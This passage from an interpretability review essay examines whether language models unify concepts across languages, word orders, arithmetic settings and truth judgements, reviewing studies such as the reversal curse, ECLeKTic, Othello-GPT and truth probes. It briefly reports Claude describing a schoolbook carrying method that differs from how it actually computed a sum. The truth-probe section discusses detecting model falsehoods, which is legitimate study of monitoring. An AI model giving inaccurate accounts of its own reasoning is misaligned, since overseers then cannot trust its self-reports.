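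*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar sequence by tracking features in BLOOM across training checkpoints. At the 6-billion-token checkpoint, conjunctions and relative pronouns had separate features in each language, and the shared features mostly detected punctuation. Later, some of the separate features merged, and a shared feature for "boss" appeared. By the final stage, the model had shared features for more complex patterns, such as an adjective followed by a preposition.

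Körner and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear language-specific stage in EuroLLM. Early in training, patching across languages already worked nearly as well as patching from English. EuroLLM could have gone through the same stage as BLOOM before its first checkpoint, which comes after about 48 billion tokens. BLOOM already had many shared features by 55 billion tokens.

Their two other models fit this explanation. Apertus 8B changed little after its first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2, which has checkpoints from 1 billion tokens, kept improving, though Körner and colleagues attribute this to how little foreign text it saw. If common nouns merge within the first hundred billion tokens, studies whose first checkpoint comes later will miss most of the process.

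### What stays separate

Even models that share representations across languages in their middle layers keep many language-specific mechanisms. In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs, the mechanisms for choosing words such as "the" and "a" remained largely specific to each language. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since French articles, unlike English ones, depend on the noun's gender. The vocabulary often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the models used their first few layers to reassemble them, which left fewer layers for working with the meaning.

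Languages with little training data are less well connected to the shared space, particularly when the model writes in them. EuroLLM's translation accuracy was generally higher for languages with a larger share of the training data. Its developers had not included Swahili, Welsh or Cantonese. The model mostly failed on Swahili and Welsh but handled Cantonese fairly well, probably because Cantonese is similar to Mandarin. Patching made the input language matter much less, but the output language still mattered. Patching helped less with Russian (2 to 3% of the data) than with Chinese (3 to 4%), and less with Chinese than with English.

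When Riemenschneider and Frank activated the neurons they had identified from Swahili sentences, BLOOM never wrote in Swahili. It mostly wrote in English and Chinese, the two most common languages in its training data. A model can therefore connect words in a language that is rare in its training data to a concept without being able to express the concept in that language.

Training on more text that directly connects languages may help. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the developers used passages translated among many languages instead of mostly to and from English. Translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. However, the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the translated passages may not explain all of the improvement.

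The model also did worse on rare words within a single language pair. When Körner and colleagues inserted concepts from other languages, the model soon produced the most common English words correctly but almost never produced some of the rarest. Word frequency had much less effect on ordinary translation. This is some of the best evidence so far that networks unify common concepts before rare ones. It also suggests that a model can translate a rare word correctly without using a representation that works equally well for other languages.

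## Is a fact learned in one form available in another?

Facts are a harder test than common words of whether a model stores things once. A common word such as "small" appears in millions of sentences in every major language, but a fact may appear in only a few texts, all in one language or with the words in one order. Researchers find a fact that the model learned in one form and ask the model for it in another. This test also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

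These results can be hard to interpret. Tobias Meister voices Brad Pitt in the German versions of most of his films. Suppose a model can name Meister when asked in German but not in Korean. It may store German and Korean facts separately and lack this one in Korean, or it may have a single store but fail to retrieve the fact when asked in Korean. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) similarly distinguishes memorising a fact, meaning that some prompt elicits it, from recalling it, meaning that the question alone does. A correct answer in Korean is also ambiguous, because the model may have read the fact in both languages and stored it twice.

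### From "A is B" to "B is A"

The best-known failure of this kind involves only word order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest version of GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could give the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but could name the person from the description 0.0% of the time, and it rated the right name no more probable than a random one. The failure was the same in models with 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and it persisted when the training data included other celebrities whose facts appeared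 in both orders.

The models could reverse a fact if the sentence was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference. But they didn't apply it to facts they had learned in training.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity when given the parent's name only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

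### Why might a fact work in only one direction?

When a model learns to predict text from left to right, "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains it to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. The training objective seems to matter. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues made models much better at reversal by training them on text in both directions, with names kept intact. But a model trained in both directions may still have learned the fact separately in each.

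Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to the model's representations. A transformer's early layers represent the person a sentence is about, while its late layers represent the person whose name should come next. Wang and Sun suggest that the same person's representations in these two roles don't match, which would be a case of fracture.

They tested this by training small transformers on invented facts with six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife" and "husband". The training data contained both directions of each fact for some people and only one for others, and the test asked for the missing direction. In the first version, each person had a single embedding that served both as an input and as a possible answer. The models learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This score is 1 if the right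 answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) In the second version, each person had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and accuracy was 0.0% regardless of the model's depth.

Wang and Sun's second suspected cause is entanglement. Suppose that recognising person *a* activates the neurons α, recognising person *b* activates the neurons β, and the model is learning something about both. If g_a and g_b are the changes that would most increase the error for each, one training step of size η changes the representation of *a* by

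Δa = −η [ |α|² g_a + (α · β) g_b ].

The second term is interference from *b*. For example, if α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then |α|² is 2 and α · β is 1, so learning about *b* has half as much effect on *a* as learning about *a* itself. People with similar names tend to activate overlapping neurons, so facts about one can disturb the representation of the other.

To make the representations consistent, Wang and Sun trained the model to predict a representation of the answer instead of its name, and used the same early layers to represent people in both roles. The redesigned model could often reverse facts, but it did worse with more layers or when more people shared a name. Widening the layers helped only slightly. A special memory layer that gave each name nearly its own slot helped much more, but adding that layer to a standard transformer did not help.

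These experiments show that inconsistent representations are enough to prevent reversal in small models, but they are only indirect evidence about commercial models. They also give little reason to expect scale to solve the problem, since extra depth made the interference worse and extra width did little to reduce it.

### Facts found in only one language's Wikipedia

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a fact learned in one language to answer a question in another. They found Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them, and translated each question into the other 11. The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the new one. The transfer score is the same share among only the questions that the model answered correctly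 in the original language.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o scored 38.8% overall and 67.0% on transfer. Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had transfer scores between 17% and 40%. Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, although there were only 16 German questions and 28 Portuguese ones.

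The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, increasingly useful hints:

| Information in the prompt | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| Name of the original language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Title of the original article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| Text from the original article | 94.3% | 96.0% |

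The name of a language gives almost no information about the answer, so the gain from that hint suggests the model had stored some facts it couldn't retrieve from the question alone. The title hint is less clear evidence because a title can contain clues to the answer. The last row shows that the model could understand the facts across languages, but not that it had stored them.

### Does transfer improve with size?

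Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The overall score kept rising with size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 percentage points between 14 and 72 billion. Above 14 billion, the models improved mostly by knowing more facts in the original language.

Even that small gain may not be an improvement in transfer. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the transfer score depends on how reliably a model answers in the original language. If one model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly in any language, and another has a 90% chance, neither does worse when the language changes. But with one attempt per question, their transfer scores would be 50% and 90%.

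Bajpai and colleagues instead asked each question ten times per language and fitted

t = m × s,

where s is the share of right answers in the original language and t is the average share in the others. If m is 1, nothing is lost between languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters had transfer scores of 53.5% and 61%, but m was about 0.82 for both. The larger model was more reliable in general, but no better at transfer. Among four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, m also levelled off on ECLeKTic. It rose from 0.58 to 0.77 between the smallest and largest on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, but models can learn much of that material separately in each language.

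Across twenty models, including some from 2026, Bajpai and colleagues found that newer models did clearly better, but that performance improved more slowly with size than other measures had suggested. Newer models differ in more than size, so their improvement isn't necessarily an effect of scale. The amount of text in the new language may not matter much. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), GPT-5's baseline ECLeKTic score was 45.8 for transfer between languages with plenty of text, and 45.3 when the new language had little.

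### When the answers agree

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether matching answers in two languages come from the same stored fact. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and tested several 7-billion-parameter models. On average, four of the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one.

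The researchers then edited the models' parameters to make them give a false answer in one language, for example that Alan Turing was born in Paris. If French and English share the stored fact, an edit in English should also change the answer in French. In Mistral 7B, a fact known in one language was also known in another with the same script 54.7% of the time, and 37.6% of edits carried over. In BLOOM, the figures for languages with different scripts were 36% and 8.4%. Many of the matching answers across scripts therefore probably came from separate copies of the fact. The study compared only models of one size, so it doesn't show whether larger models have fewer copies.

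However, failed edits are not conclusive. A model may have learned Turing's birthplace from hundreds of texts, while the edit came from one prompt and may have changed only part of what the model stored. Results varied with the wording even within one language. A shared script can also help an edit spread between languages simply because names are spelled the same.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, addressed the other source of ambiguity by controlling the model's training data. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In some runs, they first removed selected facts from the Persian text. They tested 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, by having the model choose among the right answer and four wrong ones.

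When the researchers removed only the sentences that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton, the model still learned in Persian that he died there, probably because a sentence such as "He died there" can reveal the fact. When they removed every sentence that mentioned Einstein or any of the other subjects, most facts that the model knew in English failed to transfer. Choosing wrong answers at random also made transfer look much better than it was, because a model can guess that someone with a Persian name was born in Iran. Facts about people and places that were rare in the English text hardly transferred at all. This fits the suggestion that networks unify common concepts before rare ones, but the model had only 572 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

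These results are consistent with the evidence that languages share features in a model's middle layers. A model can have one representation of "born in" for English and Persian but still fail to connect the Persian spelling of a name with what it learned about that person in English.

### Facts that a model has but can't retrieve

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, try to separate storage from retrieval within one language. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete the passage or answer a question at the end of it. They counted it as known if, without the passage, the model could usually answer all four questions about the fact, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

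The best models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they hadn't encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they had encoded but couldn't directly recall rose, peaking at 40%. Larger models thus stored many more facts, but their ability to retrieve them didn't improve as much.

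The definitions exaggerate this gap. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose it had a 90% chance of passing each test, whatever the form. If the tests were independent, it would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, about the same gap that Calderon and colleagues found. Tests on the same fact aren't independent, so this effect can't explain the whole gap, but it makes the figures poor estimates of how much a model stores and can't retrieve. The passages also supply extra clues. For example, one lists three members of a band before the model has to name the fourth.

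The comparison between directions is fairer because each direction has two questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, so the reversal curse had become much milder. However, these facts came from ordinary training data, which could contain both orders. Rewording a question without changing its direction had no significant effect in any model.

When Calderon and colleagues gave models four possible answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But the result is also compatible with a model storing the fact in only one direction, because it could pick Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from a list by recalling the mother of each man on it.

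### Does reasoning close the gap?

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Doing so reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. In Gemini 3 Pro, it narrowed the recall gap between facts from popular and unpopular pages from 21.4 points to 12.5. The best models still failed to recall 11 to 12% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues found that when such models reasoned, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps with retrieval, though encoded facts may also be easier to work out.

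Differences in script remain a problem for reasoning models. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports 13% lower accuracy when the question and the source of the knowledge use different scripts, and attributes this partly to difficulty in matching names. Training a model to reason about how a name might be spelled in another script reduced the gap significantly. This supports the retrieval explanation, since learning to match spellings doesn't teach the model any new facts.

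However, better answers after reasoning don't show that the representation is unified. A model can translate a Korean question into German, or find a woman's son by listing likely sons and checking who their mothers are. Either method can produce the answer while the representations stay separate.

### How to tell separate storage from failed retrieval

A better experiment would use invented people, so that researchers know exactly what the model has read about them. They could train a model on ten facts about each person in German, and mention the same people in Korean only in neutral sentences that make their names familiar. Oji and colleagues included a version of this control in Persian.

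If the model can't answer questions about these people in Korean, the researchers could teach it one of the ten facts in Korean and ask about the other nine. If the facts are in a shared store that the Korean name doesn't lead to, learning one fact might connect the name to that store and make the other nine available. If German and Korean facts are stored separately, the model should learn only the fact it was taught. Testing a second group of people, whom the model is taught nothing new about in Korean, would show how much of any improvement comes from practice with Korean questions.

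To interpret right answers, the researchers would teach the model other facts in both languages, then change some of them using many varied German texts. If the Korean answers change too, the model uses the same stored fact for both languages. If they don't, but the new answers carry over to unfamiliar German wordings, the model probably has two copies. The same design would work for word order, with "A is B" in place of German and "B is A" in place of Korean. Repeating the experiment with several sizes of one model family would show whether larger models keep fewer copies of a fact or just retrieve the copies they have more reliably.

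## Do models apply one procedure or many local rules?

A model can store a fact and look it up, but it has to work out a sum or the result of a move in a board game. It might do this with one general procedure, or with many local rules that each cover only some of the inputs. Researchers who have examined how networks compute these results have mostly found many local rules.

Using many local rules doesn't by itself make a concept fractured. A child who adds in columns relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15. Each entry is a local rule, but the child uses the same table for apples and bricks. Addition would be fractured, in Kumar and colleagues' sense, only if the child had one table for apples and another for bricks. So how a network adds is a separate question from whether it adds the same way everywhere.

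### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that lies between it and another of the player's discs. Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal moves, although nobody gave it the rules or any information about the board.

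Li et al. could recover the contents of the squares from the network's activations, but apparently only with a non-linear probe. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg raised this to over 99% by labelling the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's perspective.

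Researchers can miss a simple representation if they test for a slightly wrong concept. For example, let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × p = 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it can't compute this product, even if the network encodes both m and p perfectly.

The network also seems to use the same "mine" and "yours" code for both players, although it could have learned one code for black's turns and another for white's. A stricter test would be to train the probe only on black's turns and evaluate it on white's.

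The network uses this board to choose its moves. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.7 errors without the added direction and 0.10 with it.

### Rules for particular squares

Work from 2024 found that the network works out the board using many small rules, each tied to particular squares. For example, if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't do this for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result.

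Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons of this kind in just three layers identified about 75% of them very accurately. The network may have a compact algorithm as well as these many rules.

A transformer runs through its layers once for each move, and each neuron gives only one output per run. To check sixty squares at once for enclosed lines of discs, the network therefore needs something like sixty copies of the check. A person can reuse one procedure because they can look at the squares one after another. One could call the network's concept of enclosing a line fractured, since the rule is the same in every row, but the copies follow from how the network computes.

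Othello-GPT can't work out the board by updating the previous move's board either. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and the network has eight. So at least some of the duplication probably comes from the architecture, not from training that failed to merge rules it could have merged.

The endgame gives better evidence of separate mechanisms for the same job. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves in endgames, so the shortcut seems to work alongside the usual mechanism.

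### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture of rules when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The model works along two paths at once:

- On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

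Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the approximate path's estimate of 92. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be right to within five. The model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1, because the approximate path adds the full numbers. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including the carried 1.

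The last-digit path is a lookup table much like the child's. It needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, whereas memorising every sum of two numbers below 100 would take 10,000.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and their small contributions add up to give 158 the highest total.

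In Llama 3 8B, the researchers could replace all but about 200 neurons in each of the later layers with their average activity and still get mostly correct arithmetic. They matched 91% of these 200 or so neurons per layer to types of rule. Their criterion was fairly loose, requiring only that a neuron's strongest responses overlap by more than 60% with those the rule predicted.

The evidence from disabling neurons is stronger. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit it. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

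About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Addition and division are different concepts, and a selective network should treat them differently, so this isn't a sign of fracture. Testing for fracture would require comparing additions in different settings, but all the problems in this experiment had the same bare format.

Further training didn't replace the rules with a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia 6.9B from 23,000 training steps, when it first became good at arithmetic, to 143,000. The final set of rules developed gradually, and at each stage the neurons that remained in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Disabling the relevant rules caused large drops in accuracy throughout training. The researchers saw no sign of the late replacement that happens in grokked modular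 addition.

The larger model, Llama 3 70B, also used local rules. Disabling the rules that applied to a problem did the most damage there too. But comparing two sizes of one model isn't enough to tell whether the larger one uses fewer rules or uses them in more settings.

### Numbers on a set of dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a roughly as

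h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

with a pair of cosine and sine terms for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of weights that converts these nine values into the model's activations. The first value grows steadily with the number. Each pair is like a dial that makes a full turn every T steps, so the dial for T = 10 shows the last digit and the dial for T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. A point that moves forward while it turns traces a helix, which is what the researchers call this representation.

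The sum 36 + 59 shows how addition works on the dials. On the dial for T = 10, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is five steps, so the sum ends in 5. On the dial for T = 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, or 95 steps. In principle this dial gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so with a little noise a model could place the sum only somewhere near 95. Neighbouring digits on the dial for T = 10 are ten times as far apart.

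To test whether the models use this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the activations and inserted the fitted version of one number into a run on a different sum. In GPT-J, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. GPT-J appears to add the numbers in stages. Attention heads bring the two numbers to the position of the answer, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

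However, the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as networks that grokked modular addition. The step could be a single general operation or many neurons that each handle a few cases.

The dials and the rules may therefore describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds when the dial for T = 10 points to 5 looks like a rule for sums that end in 5. One that responds to part of the dial for T = 100 looks like a rule for a range of sums, such as 90 to 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activity of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J as readings from such dials, and the modelled neurons performed about 75% as well as the real ones. Claude's two paths also resemble a coarse dial and a last-digit dial.

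Nikankin and colleagues' experiments can't show whether models apply one procedure or many local rules. Even if a model used a single procedure, disabling the neurons that respond to one part of a dial would do the most damage to sums in that part. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use periodic features like the dial, but argue that these are only part of a larger mechanism. Their argument seems fair for now, since the helix captures most of the information about each number but doesn't explain how the model combines two of them.

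### Does the same addition serve every context?

The best evidence of reuse comes from the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also activated on some surprising texts. In a table of astronomical observations, the model had to predict when a measurement would end. The measurement had started at six minutes past the hour, and earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the feature helped predict an end time of 45 minutes past. The feature also activated on a financial table whose costs rose by a regular amount.

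In another text, the model had to give the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. So a rule the model uses for plain sums also helps it date a citation that contains no plus sign. This is the kind of reuse that matters for the consolidation hypothesis, even though the model adds by combining many local rules.

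The model can also use the result as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 would normally make it answer 9. Other features detect that there is more to calculate, and the model multiplies 9 by 3 instead.

However, Lindsey and colleagues started from texts in which the feature was active, so their search would miss any additions the model does without it. Estimating how fractured addition is would require collecting many sums with these last digits, in word problems, tables, dates and code, and counting how often the model uses the feature. Sums about pencils and chickens, which GPT-3 handled differently, would be a natural place to start. The researchers also say that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

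Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on other operations in GPT-J. The table gives the effect of inserting the fitted helix as a share of the effect of inserting the real activations. The last column gives the same share for nine directions chosen by principal component analysis.

| Task | Helix | Nine principal directions |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
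| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

The helix does well for addition and subtraction but misses something that the other tasks use. Even the good scores don't show that the model uses the same helix across tasks, because the researchers fitted a new one for each task. Two tasks could have helices of the same shape that point in different directions, and both would score well. Inserting a helix fitted on addition into a subtraction problem would be a better test. GPT-J may also represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. The researchers infer this from a jump at 100 along the main direction in which its activations vary.

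An experiment with planetary orbits comes closer to showing a procedure that changes with the context. Vafa and co-authors (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did well, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A single law governed all the systems, so the model had apparently learned different approximations for different cases. However, the experiment shows what the model learned after further training, and the model could have predicted orbits accurately without representing forces at all.

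### One representation for several tasks

Conversely, many different procedures can reuse one representation. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tests this in newer Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word, the lens finds a direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The lens averages this effect over a thousand texts, so the direction should reflect the concept more than any particular use of it.

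The researchers used these directions to swap one concept for another. If an activation has a strength of 5 along the direction for "France" and 1 along the direction for "China", the swap exchanges the two strengths and changes nothing else. They made the same swap in several prompts about France. If the model uses the same representation for every task, it should give China's capital, language and continent instead of France's, and in this example it did.

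They repeated the swap on sixteen tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers. It produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. Models may do arithmetic on small numbers with another representation, such as the helix, which need not align with the directions for words like "seven".

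The swap had no effect on some tasks. In one test, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped Spanish for French. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

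The same thing happened with line length. The model can break lines at about the right width and can count the characters in a line when asked. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. This changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

The model uses different representations of the same length for different tasks, which one could call fracture. But it might count the characters only once and then copy the total into another form to report it. One could test this by altering the representation that controls line breaks and checking whether the reported count changes too. If it does, both tasks depend on the same count; otherwise, the model probably counts twice.

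The researchers also compared models of different sizes on questions with a hidden intermediate step. A model has to identify a spider before it can give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

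With only 50 questions, the difference could be partly due to chance, and there was no gain from Sonnet to Opus. Anthropic also hasn't published the models' sizes or training data. A larger model might represent "spider" more strongly, which would make the swap work better without any merging. The lens also works on open models, so researchers could repeat the test with France and China on several sizes of one model family and check whether the same swap changes the answers to more tasks in larger models.

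## Do models have one representation of truth?

"Paris is in France" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" differ in subject and sentence structure, but both are true. A single representation of truth would therefore have to be more abstract than a representation of *three* or *France*. It would also be useful to developers, who want to detect when a model writes something it represents as false. Several groups have trained probes for this. They can train a probe only on statements people can check, but they would mostly want to use it on statements people can't check. It will work on those only if the model represents truth the same way in both cases.

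### From labelled statements to a direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, half of them false. They ran Llama 2 models on each one and recorded the activations at the end of the sentence, where activation patching had shown that the model's state affects whether it labels the statement true or false. The truth direction is then

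θ = average activation for true statements − average activation for false ones.

A linear probe with weights θ subtracts the overall average activation from a new statement's activation, then takes the dot product of the result with θ. It classifies the statement as true if this score is positive. For example, if true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). A statement at (2.5, 6) has an unusual second component, but this doesn't affect its score, which is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 5 = 1, so the probe classifies it as true.

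The models represent something about truth beyond how likely a sentence is. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, so a direction found this way could have represented only likelihood, but negation separates the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability the model gave it was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negated versions. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes separated true from false statements well on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on some sets where they conflict.

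### Is the direction more general in larger models?

Marks and Tegmark claim that linear representations of truth emerge with scale, and that larger models represent truth more abstractly, across more varied topics and sentence forms. They compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The 70-billion-parameter model used the same direction for both. Probes also transferred better in the two larger models. When trained on both kinds of comparison, they were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations.

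This is some of the most direct evidence that adding parameters merges representations, because the models come from one family and the statements were easy enough for all of them to get right. But the evidence covers only three models, and transfer between probes doesn't show that a model uses the direction.

To test that, the researchers shifted the activations for false translations along θ and measured how much more the model then favoured the label "TRUE":

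effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently as it treats true ones. They also did the reverse, and the table averages the two effects. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, chooses the direction that best separates the training examples instead of the difference between averages.

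| Statements used to find the direction | Averages, 13B | Averages, 70B | Logistic regression, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

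With logistic regression, every effect is much larger in the bigger model, but the 13-billion-parameter model mostly does as well when the directions are found with averages. So size may have affected how easy a usable direction was to find more than whether the model had one. The last row is also a reason for caution, because in the smaller model a direction for likely text changed the answers more than a direction found from both kinds of number comparison. All these tests used Spanish translations, where a direction for likelihood should work almost as well as one for truth, so negated translations would have been a better test.

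### What "not" does to a truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that an earlier truth probe failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average for the statement's topic and sentence type, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

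Moving from false to true therefore changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in plain statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. The dot product of these two changes is

4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

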